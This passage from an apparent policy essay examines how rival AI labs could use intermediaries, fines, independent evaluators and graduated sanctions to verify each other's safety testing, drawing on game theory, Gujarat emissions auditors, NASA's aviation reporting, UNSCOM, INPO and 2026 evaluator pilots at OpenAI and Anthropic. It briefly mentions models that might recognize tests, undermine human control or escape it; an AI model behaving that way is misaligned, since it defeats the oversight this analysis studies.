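An intermediary between labs A and B could run the tests itself. B's staff would have no access to A's model, so they couldn't use the tests to distill it or to learn when A plans to release it, which would reduce the reward for cheating. But the tests would no longer draw on B's testers, who have seen similar faults in their own models and have a competitive reason to search hard for them in A's.

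Another job for the intermediary is to hold the rivals' secrets. Rival A could deposit its training records and rival B its test questions, and the intermediary would tell them only whether the questions appear in the records. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI systems* (2025) argues that outside evaluation of closed models works only if it protects both sides' information. But a body that stores several rivals' secrets also attracts thieves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

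An intermediary could also assess private evidence and announce a single finding to both labs at the same time, so that they can suspend and resume cooperation together.

The remaining job is to judge disputes. A judge would decide whether the rate limit that stalled B's tests was a violation and, if so, what A owes B.

These jobs can be split among several bodies. A tester that judged complaints about its own tests would have a conflict of interest, and people are slow to admit mistakes to an office that can punish them. In some industries, competitors do the testing. American nuclear operators, for example, lend staff to a common institute to review one another's plants.

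### How reports can restore cooperation

In theory, rivals with private evidence don't need an intermediary if they talk to each other. *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (Kandori and Matsushima, 1998) studies repeated games in which each player sees only its own signals about the others, as in a cartel whose members suspect secret price cuts. At the end of each round, the players announce what they saw. They all hear the same announcements and can base their next move on the same record, but it is difficult to get them to tell the truth.

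Suppose A sees a bad signal about B. If announcing it triggers the five-quarter suspension from the earlier example, A loses about 6 in future cooperation, so A reports a clean result. If B must instead pay A a fine for every bad report, A reports a violation every quarter. B then pays whether or not it cheats, so the fine doesn't deter it.

Kandori and Matsushima's solution is to make each player's payoff independent of its own reports. This is easiest with three or more players. Suppose A tests B, B tests C, and C tests A. When A reports a violation by B, B pays a fine of 5 to C, so A neither gains nor loses by reporting it.

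With a false alarm rate of α = 0.1 and a detection rate of β = 0.5, a violation raises B's expected fine by (0.5 − 0.1) × 5 = 2, which cancels what B gains by cheating. An honest lab pays an average of 0.5 per quarter for false alarms but receives 0.5 from the others' false alarms, so it keeps the full payoff of 3. With only two labs, the fine has to go to an outsider, such as a charity, and the average payoff falls to 2.5.

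| What a bad report about B causes | What A does | Average payoff per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| **Both labs suspend cooperation** | Never reports a violation | 1, because nothing deters cheating |
| **B pays A** | Always reports a violation | 1, because nothing deters cheating |
| **B pays a charity** | Has no reason to lie | 2.5 |
| **B pays a third lab** | Has no reason to lie | 3 |

B would pay the fine if the others could expel it for refusing. At a discount factor of δ = 0.9, B would lose about 18 if expelled.

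The theorem also requires evidence that distinguishes one suspect's cheating from another's. Tests of a single lab's model can meet this condition, but a leak of a new model's details can't if four rivals had early access to the model.

Olivier Compte, who published a similar result in the same year, showed that players can gain by delaying their reports for several rounds. The delay fixes the weakness of reviews that cover three quarters, in which a lab with two clean quarters can cheat safely in the third. If an intermediary collected the signals and revealed nothing until the end, no lab would know when it was safe to cheat.

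A tells the truth only because it has no reason to lie, so any small interest outside the agreement can change its answer. Competitors have many such interests. For example, A could falsely accuse B to delay B's next release, or agree with C to share the fines. This is the best argument for giving the job to an outsider with no products to sell.

Even an honest outsider might not work hard. If it earns the same whatever it reports, it also earns the same for running 50 test conversations as for 5,000. The labs could check its effort by secretly planting a fault that a thorough tester would almost certainly find and a careless one would probably miss.

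The intermediary can also run its own tests. Suppose the labs raise an alarm only when both its tests and B's indicate a violation. If the two sets of tests make independent errors, α falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and β from 0.5 to 0.25. The highest average payoff that two honest labs can get when they punish each other by suspension then rises from 2.5 to about 2.92. The gain is smaller if A's model recognizes both sets of tests, because both will then be wrong at the same time.

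### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what makes outside inspectors honest comes from Gujarat, India. The state required its most polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to test a different system over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to the new system and left the rest under the old rules.

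Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them from a central fund, at a flat fee high enough to cover a proper audit. Engineers from independent technical colleges visited a random sample of the factories to repeat some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors often reported emissions just below the limit. Under the new system, they were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so the difference came from the rules rather than from hiring more honest people.

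The factories then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to factories under the old rules, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Those factories had the most to fear because the regulator tended to penalize only extreme violations. Accurate reports might have reduced pollution much less without a regulator ready to act on them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the main reforms together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. A simple calculation shows why the repeat measurements probably mattered. Suppose an auditor gains b by falsifying a report, a second team rechecks a share r of reports, and an auditor who is caught loses L. Honesty pays if

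rL ≥ b.

If the second team rechecks one report in five, being caught must cost the auditor at least five times what it gains by lying.

AI labs could copy most of this system. They could pay into a common fund, draw evaluators at random from an approved list, and have a second evaluator repeat a fifth of the tests on a saved copy of the same model. Finding a standard to compare the results with would be harder. Two competent teams can test the same model and disagree about whether it is dangerous, while an engineer can measure smoke again and get nearly the same number.

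### Aviation's reporting system

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their clearance to land allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made almost the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

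The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1975 by inviting pilots and controllers to report such incidents without fear of punishment. Many distrusted this promise because the FAA also wrote the rules and penalized people who broke them. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had technical expertise and no power to discipline pilots, to collect the reports.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 and still works in much the same way. A pilot sends NASA a report with a strip that identifies the sender. NASA's analysts may call the pilot with questions, then send the strip back and remove identifying details before anyone else sees the report. The FAA may not use these reports to punish the sender, and it waives penalties for most unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes.

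NASA has received more than two million reports and states that it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The FAA, which regulates the pilots, has paid for most of the program. Its funding did not destroy their trust, apparently because NASA controlled the reporters' names. In Gujarat, payment mattered because the payer also chose the auditor.

A similar system could help labs with honest mistakes. If an engineer at A discovered that B had tested the wrong version of a model, the engineer could tell the intermediary, which would correct the record and warn other labs about the cause. But it can't deter deliberate cheating, because it rules out punishment. It also can't show how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary. Labs that want both candor and deterrence would need to separate the office that receives confessions from the one that investigates violations.

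### UN inspections in Iraq

The UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. UNSCOM had few employees of its own, so it borrowed inspectors whose governments continued to pay them. It also relied on governments for aerial photographs and, as Iraq got better at hiding evidence, for help listening to Iraqi communications.

In 1999, The Washington Post reported that American intelligence agencies had exploited this dependence by using the inspections as cover to install equipment that intercepted Iraqi military communications, without telling UNSCOM's leaders. Iraq had for years accused the inspectors of spying, and the accusation now looked at least partly true.

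By then the inspections had stopped. The inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and some of the bombs hit security units that guarded Saddam Hussein. UNSCOM never returned. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with a new commission, whose inspectors were UN employees. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that they get none in return. Iraq did not let the new inspectors in until November 2002.

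UNSCOM destroyed large quantities of chemical weapons even though Iraq had obstructed its inspectors from the beginning and members of the Security Council disagreed about how hard to press. The spying added to these problems by giving Iraq a good reason to refuse access and making other governments less willing to defend the inspectors.

AI evaluators could create the same suspicion without anyone intending it. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If one of its researchers remarked at one company that a certain training method looked unpromising, the company might guess that its rival had already tried it. OpenAI's plan for outside assessors, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. Chinese labs would find an evaluator that belongs to the US government even harder to accept.

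### AI evaluators and who pays them

METR, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI do much of the outside testing of advanced models. METR is private, and the other two are government bodies. CAISI, whose full name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the US Commerce Department. Smaller groups such as Apollo Research and Transluce also test models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluators often get too little access, information and time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food.

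Money is probably not the main threat to their independence. Taxpayers fund the two government institutes. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. In the past it accepted free computing from AI companies for its research, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. Transluce will take no payment from OpenAI, which will cover only computing, equipment and office space, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI pays some outside testers or subsidizes their computing, but never ties this support to their results, according to Stan Ventures, a marketing company.

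Funding from elsewhere can raise other doubts. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and has long warned of AI disasters. A lab that distrusts the movement might suspect these evaluators of exaggerating danger, even if they took no money from its rivals.

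### Who lets the evaluators in

Developers control access to their models, which can influence an evaluator much as repeat business influenced the auditors in Gujarat. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its model evaluations and marks each as a partnership or as done without the company. Its evaluations of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are partnerships. The exception is an evaluation of models that anyone can download from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Qwen. An evaluator can still download DeepSeek's next model after offending the company, but may lose the access its work depends on if it offends OpenAI.

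Anthropic has promised the deepest access. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it began giving a METR team "employee-like" access in October 2026. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it. It also signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord does not change who selects them, and Anthropic itself chose METR.

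OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September. In November OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the pilots fell well short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

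Transluce agreed that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Its staff have six weeks from early December to review some of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar faults, using a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model. OpenAI must approve each team member and every request for more access. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Apollo Research put six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine human control (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). By December 4, Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the work (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*). The limits might prevent Apollo from determining whether the models could act against users or whether safeguards would detect such actions.

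The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, a proposed American law that OpenAI supports, would take some of this control away from the companies by requiring the leading labs to admit outside evaluators, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Its effect would depend on who chose the evaluators and what they could see.

### Who controls publication

OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* presents the company's confidentiality and publication terms for outside testers as a matter of transparency. Transluce's contract shows how much such terms can keep out of a published report. Transluce has the final say over its report, but OpenAI can read it first and ask Transluce to remove trade secrets and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board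 will get the complete report.

METR publishes its conclusions about Anthropic but not all the evidence behind them. In 2025 it asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions its assessment depended on, but it could not publish the answers. In 2026 it tried to mark the conclusions that rested on private evidence, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Apollo Research and Transluce have secured the right to explain publicly how restrictions affected their work. That right is a useful minimum, because it lets readers discount a clean report from an evaluator who saw little.

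A redacted report may not be enough for two rivals, however, because B needs to know whether A's unreleased model is dangerous or whether A trained on B's tests. The labs could agree that the evaluator will always announce one of a few standard verdicts, such as "no violation found", "violation found" or "access too limited to judge", and that neither lab may edit the verdict. The evaluator could then give both labs the same verdict while keeping the evidence confidential.

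In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects that it may be too early for an independent body to rule on whether a model is safe. Companies seldom make safety claims that an outsider could prove or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might escape human control. The body could much more easily defend a ruling on whether a company handed over the right model.

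### What happens after a bad finding

Developers seldom respond publicly to outside evaluators' findings. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and colleagues collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classified 179 as significant risks. For 154 of these (86%), they found no public record of a specific and proportionate response, such as a model change or a new safeguard that the company linked to the finding. Governments or lawmakers took up 40 of 211 adverse findings, but only one of those led to binding action.

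The true response rate is probably higher, because a company that fixed a fault quietly, or without crediting the evaluator, would count as not responding. But other labs and the public can't see a quiet fix either, so B can't tell whether A repaired a fault or ignored it unless someone tests the model again.

None of the main evaluators can order a developer to fix a problem. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is not trying to impose requirements on developers. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change companies' behavior. Bogen also wants mandatory fixes and a clear division of responsibility.

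| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who pays** | Mainly METR's donors | Transluce pays its staff, and OpenAI covers computing | Taxpayers |
| **Who grants access** | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | Mostly the developers, by agreement |
| **Who controls publication** | METR, with some evidence confidential | Transluce, subject to redactions and a ban on results about internal models | The institutes, within their agreements with developers |
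| **After a bad finding** | Anthropic decides what to fix | OpenAI decides, and a board committee sees the full report | The developer decides |

These evaluators publish unwelcome results. METR reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents had gaps, and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring. According to NPR, another METR assessment of how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research led some people in the field to call for new regulation. The evaluators seem more willing to criticize than able to get problems fixed.

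Two labs, A and B, could supply that power through a contract that sets a deadline for answering each serious finding and requires the same evaluator to test the repaired model. If A missed the deadline, the evaluator would automatically tell B. A would keep control of its model, but it could no longer ignore the finding without B knowing.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators get much of their information from a company's own employees, which became a sensitive matter at OpenAI in October 2026. On October 9 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that, according to OpenAI, an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

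The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI maintains that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

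The public record does not show which account is right. The researchers may have shared material unrelated to METR's work, or OpenAI may have used a broad confidentiality rule against people whose disclosures embarrassed it. Both could be partly true, because a rule that leaves employees guessing what they may tell an evaluator makes honest misunderstandings likely and selective punishment easy.

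Whichever account is right, the episode can discourage other employees from speaking up if, for example, they notice that a rival's testers received a doctored model. According to NPR, OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo Research requires Apollo to involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can get formal statements about what they learn informally. But an employee with something awkward to report would still have to let the employer know. The FAA gave up this kind of control when it let NASA remove pilots' names.

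A testing agreement should state what employees may tell the intermediary and protect those who disclose it. It could name categories of information that are always safe to disclose, such as which model version the testers received. An independent person could rule on doubtful cases before an employee speaks, so that employees don't have to risk their jobs to find out what is allowed.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

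The largest AI companies want to create an intermediary of their own. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that the United States set up a body to test the most powerful models before release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokerage firms. Hassabis expected the industry to provide most of the funding, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

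Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering something similar that month. A draft executive order then stalled. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta advised President Trump against the idea, according to Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026). The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further, according to an account by The Information relayed in 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (2026).

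The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were in talks before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination on September 12. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later. On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the group, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

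李 says SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, work out how labs should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to test new models adequately and wanted SAFA to supplement its work, but nobody had settled how the two would divide the testing.

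Membership was also open. The planners did not expect Meta or most developers of openly available models to face evaluation at first, though SAFA's standards could cover them once their models reached a certain level of ability. SAFA would set that level, so its founders could influence which competitors had to meet its standards.

The reported candidates show how small the pool of experts is. The working group considered Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano as scientific advisers. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. If he took the post and stayed on the board, SAFA would have an adviser with a formal duty to the owner of a lab it was judging. The list for other senior posts included former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and the group had not yet approached everyone on it.

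### How far the FINRA comparison goes

FINRA is a private body funded by its members, but federal law gives it much of its power. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel its members, and an expelled firm effectively loses its business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

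No law would require labs to join SAFA, and no agency would oversee it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the companies have not specified its enforcement powers. A lab that disliked a ruling could leave and keep selling its models. Leaving would hurt the lab only if customers, insurers or governments cared about membership, so threatening to expel it would have the same weakness as threatening to end a treaty that the other side wants to leave.

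A body with legal powers can also miss warnings. An internal review in 2009 found that FINRA had missed several about Allen Stanford, a financier who defrauded investors of about $7 billion. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…* (Steele, 2026) draws on financial regulation to argue that industry bodies can do a narrow job but can't replace public oversight. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) argues that choices made at the start will decide whether a FINRA-style body works.

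Smaller competitors such as Cohere also suspect the largest labs of using safety to restrain competition. Some people in the industry fear that SAFA would raise barriers against developers of open models. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and officials sometimes create new institutions mainly to respond to public concern. A body without government supervision would depend more on how courts apply antitrust law.

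As of early December 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have launched SAFA. Its reported plan covers standards and possibly tests, but not settling disputes between members, so two labs that wanted to test each other would still need their own contract and judge. SAFA could help them most through its list of certified auditors, if it assigned them at random and paid them from a common fund. Neither arrangement appears in the reports on the plan.

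## Responding to violations in steps

When an independent evaluator finds that lab A or lab B broke their agreement, the labs still have to decide how to respond. The partnership would not last if they ended it over any finding, but forgiving every finding would let either lab cheat without consequences. A graduated response starts mild and becomes harsher with stronger evidence, more serious breaches or repeated breaches. People who share forests, fisheries and irrigation canals have used such responses for centuries.

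### Why lasting commons start with small penalties

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom identified eight features that long-lasting arrangements for sharing a natural resource had in common. The fifth was graduated sanctions, penalties that depend on the seriousness and context of the offense. In Japanese villages that shared mountain meadows, a guard who caught someone cutting grass out of season might settle for a little cash and sake. Villagers who kept offending faced much heavier penalties.

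Ostrom thought a small first penalty could work because most offenders are not committed cheats. A family in trouble may break a rule once, and a heavy fine would leave it resentful and less willing to comply later. A light fine shows the family that somebody noticed and reassures the neighbors, who are willing to follow the rules as long as they believe that others do.

Unclear evidence is another reason to start with a mild penalty. Suppose one lab in 20 cheats every quarter and the rest never do, and monitoring has a false alarm rate of α = 0.1 and a detection rate of β = 0.5. After one alarm, the chance that the lab is cheating is 21%. A second alarm in the next quarter raises it to 57%, and a third to 87%, if the errors are independent. A severe penalty after one alarm would therefore fall on an honest lab about four times out of five.

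*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) analyzed 91 studies of Ostrom's principles and found the principles well supported. The evidence for one of them, graduated sanctions, is more mixed. *Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021) examined the written rules of 24 commons in the Netherlands, England and Spain, each of which lasted at least 180 years. The commoners mainly reserved graduated sanctions for immediate threats to the resource, and those who were free to govern themselves used fewer sanctions of any kind. One likely reason is that enforcement takes effort and money, since somebody has to catch the offender, collect the fine and perhaps go to court.

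This sample contains only long-lived commons, so it can't show whether commons that collapsed had punished violations differently. It also leaves out informal penalties, such as a quiet word from a neighbor, which don't appear in the archives. In a computer simulation by Zosh et al., graduated fines emerged only under certain conditions, and simulated users who elected their own representatives managed the resource fairly well without such fines. Mild first penalties are clearly compatible with lasting cooperation, but nobody has shown that they are necessary for it.

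Labs can also gain more from one offense than villagers can. A villager who cuts grass early gets a few extra bundles, while a lab might copy an ability that took its rival months to develop.

### Short punishments and paid exceptions

Governments face a similar choice in trade agreements. A government that wants free trade may still raise a tariff because a surge of imports has made a domestic industry desperate and politically powerful. George Downs and David Rocke argued in 1995 that uncertainty about such pressure leads governments to prefer limited punishments. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) summarizes their model, in which each side punishes a breach for a set number of rounds and then resumes cooperation. A bad year in one country then doesn't end the agreement, but shorter punishments support less cooperation.

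Rosendorff and Milner studied an alternative, the escape clause, which lets a government openly break a rule for a while if it accepts an agreed penalty. In return, its partners don't retaliate. The main postwar trade agreement, GATT, had such a clause for industries seriously injured by imports. A country that used it had to compensate the exporting countries or accept equivalent trade barriers from them.

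An escape clause lets a party skip a round, pay for it and come back, but whether this works depends on the price. Suppose that A normally gains 2 by breaking its agreement with B, but would gain 25 in the rare quarter before a major release, when it badly needs the engineers who support B's tests. At a discount factor of δ = 0.9, future cooperation is worth about 18 to A, so without an escape clause A would break the agreement that quarter and give up future cooperation. With the clause, A will skip every round if the price is below 2 and will prefer to leave if it is above 18. A price of 3 would keep A in the agreement and fully compensate B, whose payoff falls from 3 to 0 when it complies alone.

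Countries do seem to use clauses more when they owe less compensation for using them. Antidumping duties, which a country can impose when it decides that foreign goods are unfairly cheap, require no compensation. Rosendorff and Milner cite 77 American antidumping petitions between 1994 and 1999, about 13 a year, compared with 92 cases under the American escape clause between 1975 and 1990, about six a year. The comparison is rough because the periods differ.

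An escape clause is practical for suspicious partners because B doesn't have to judge whether A's excuse is true, only check that A has given up what the clause requires. But the clause works only for departures that A announces, such as postponing a round of tests. It can't cover withheld findings or copying, which are useful to A only as long as B doesn't know. The clause also has to require A to give up something of value. When Russia exempted all its sites from New START inspections in 2022, it gave up nothing in exchange and set no date for inspections to resume.

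### The temptation to forget a breach

Labs that can talk to each other may agree to skip a suspension that hurts both, just as a cartel might agree to skip a price war. In the running example, each lab would gain 2 per quarter by skipping it. A can foresee this before it cheats, so the threat of suspension doesn't deter it.

Farrell and Maskin (1989) objected in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* that the standard theory tests only whether one player would gain by abandoning a punishment alone. They call an agreement weakly renegotiation-proof if it never puts the players in a position that is worse for both than another position under the same agreement. Permanent mutual punishment does not meet this condition, because both players would rather go back to cooperating.

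They propose that the violator accept a loss that benefits the victim before cooperation resumes. In the two-lab example, A, the violator, complies for a quarter while B does not, and then both comply again.

| Quarter | A | B | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Violates | Complies | 5 | 0 |
| **2** | Complies, as penance | Violates, with permission | 0 | 5 |
| **3** | Complies | Complies | 3 | 3 |

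B now has no reason to forget the breach, since it gets 5 during A's penance and would get only 3 by waiving it. If A refused the penance, it would get 1 instead of 0 this quarter but would postpone the penance to the next quarter, when it could have had 3. A therefore accepts if 3δ is at least 1. Penance deters the original violation if δ is at least 2/3, as does contrite tit for tat, which produces the same sequence after an accident. Two quarters of penance would be enough for a δ as low as 0.58.

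Contrite tit for tat therefore also gives the injured lab a reason to insist on amends. *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) credits the economist Eric van Damme with showing that allowing renegotiation doesn't change the discount factors at which cooperation can be sustained in the prisoner's dilemma.

In other games, renegotiation does restrict what players can sustain. For example, Farrell and Maskin calculate that two firms competing on price can share the full monopoly profit only if each gets at least almost a third of it. *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) corrects an error in one of the proofs by making the conditions slightly more demanding, but the basic idea still holds.

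For labs, the larger difficulty is that penance, like a fine paid to B, gives B a reason to report violations that never happened. Sending the fine to a third lab or a charity would remove that reason, but then B gains nothing from the penalty, and A may persuade it to drop the matter. The labs can have both honest reports and a credible penalty if an evaluator with nothing to gain from a guilty verdict decides whether A broke the agreement, while B still benefits from the penalty and so has a reason to enforce it.

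### How nuclear operators discipline one another

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran America's other reactors saw that one careless operator could ruin them all. That December, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described INPO's methods in 2011 while considering whether the oil industry should copy them.

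INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, another third were on long loans from the industry, and the rest were employees of other operators who joined for a single inspection. INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 operators and read out every site's grade. An executive whose site had received a 4 had to explain the result at the meeting. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, but no site had received one since the late 1980s.

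The grades also affected what operators paid to insure their plants. The operators jointly owned their insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which could read the grades at INPO's office and charged the best sites lower premiums. No operator had ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and would probably have lost its cover.

INPO starts by helping a plant fix its problems. When its reviewers find a large enough gap, they write it up as an area for improvement, according to INPO's Jeff Place (*Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, American Nuclear Society, 2026). The plant then has to document how it will fix the problem. INPO watches poor performers more closely and can arrange help from other plants, according to the oil spill commission. It tells the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC),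 about serious problems at particular plants.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania went through nearly all of these stages. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported widespread safety problems, including employees asleep on the job. INPO found the company's response inadequate, so it scheduled more inspections and meetings and sent sterner letters. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. A panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned the company's plan to restart it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. The gradual approach took more than three years to change the plant's management.

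The industry's record has improved greatly since INPO's founding. American reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after the accident, but by 2010 the figure had been above 90% for three years, according to Claims Journal (2010). The NRC had also tightened its rules, so the improvement can't all be credited to INPO. The Union of Concerned Scientists has sometimes criticized both bodies for lenient inspections and has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it.

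### What happened without sanctions in the chemical industry

The chemical industry also acted after a disaster damaged its reputation. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American industry's trade association adopted a program called Responsible Care in 1989 and required all its members to join. The program had ten principles and more than 100 recommended practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the program, but it never did.

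In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether the program had made its members cleaner. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business.

Companies with worse emissions than expected were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. After the program began, members also improved more slowly than non-members on this relative measure. The difference was statistically significant in the simpler comparisons, but not when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies or facilities. They therefore cautioned against concluding that the program had slowed its members' improvement, but were more confident that it had not made members improve faster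 than other companies.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and improvement sped up among non-members after 1990, possibly because the program drew public attention to them. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier, and they may have improved in ways that emissions figures don't measure, such as preparing for accidents.

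King and Lenox suspected that some companies used membership to hide poor performance, because outsiders could no longer easily tell good performers from bad ones. Under a weak testing agreement between labs, a lab that did little safety work could similarly point to its participation, and the public would have trouble distinguishing it from a lab that took the tests seriously.

The association later brought in outside verification. A federal report credited the research with helping to improve the program, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*. The results from the 1990s are therefore weak evidence of how Responsible Care works now.

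INPO's success and Responsible Care's early failure fit the view that peer pressure needs sanctions behind it, but the two industries differed in other ways. King and Lenox point out that nuclear power had fewer companies and less competition, and that the NRC could punish operators who ignored INPO. AI labs are closer to the chemical companies in that they compete fiercely and no regulator has the NRC's power to shut them down.

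INPO is having trouble recruiting newcomers who don't share the industry's history. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of the nine companies in a government pilot program for advanced reactors had joined INPO's program for suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, another of the nine, said it was too early to commit. Insurers may persuade some companies to join, because they use INPO's practices to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. AI labs would feel similar pressure only if they needed insurers or large customers that required good results in safety tests.

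### A ladder for two labs

No AI lab appears to have published a graduated response of this kind. The ladder below is a hypothetical example in which B suspects A. It combines INPO's early offers of help and pressure on chief executives with Farrell and Maskin's one-sided penalty.

| Step | Evidence required | Deadline | Cost to A | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Private query** | One suspicious result or log entry | A answers within 7 days | Staff time, and an entry in a shared record | An explanation that the logs support, with any error corrected |
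| **Repeat test** | No answer, or one that doesn't fit the logs | B finishes within 14 days | Computing for the new test | A clean result, which B confirms in writing |
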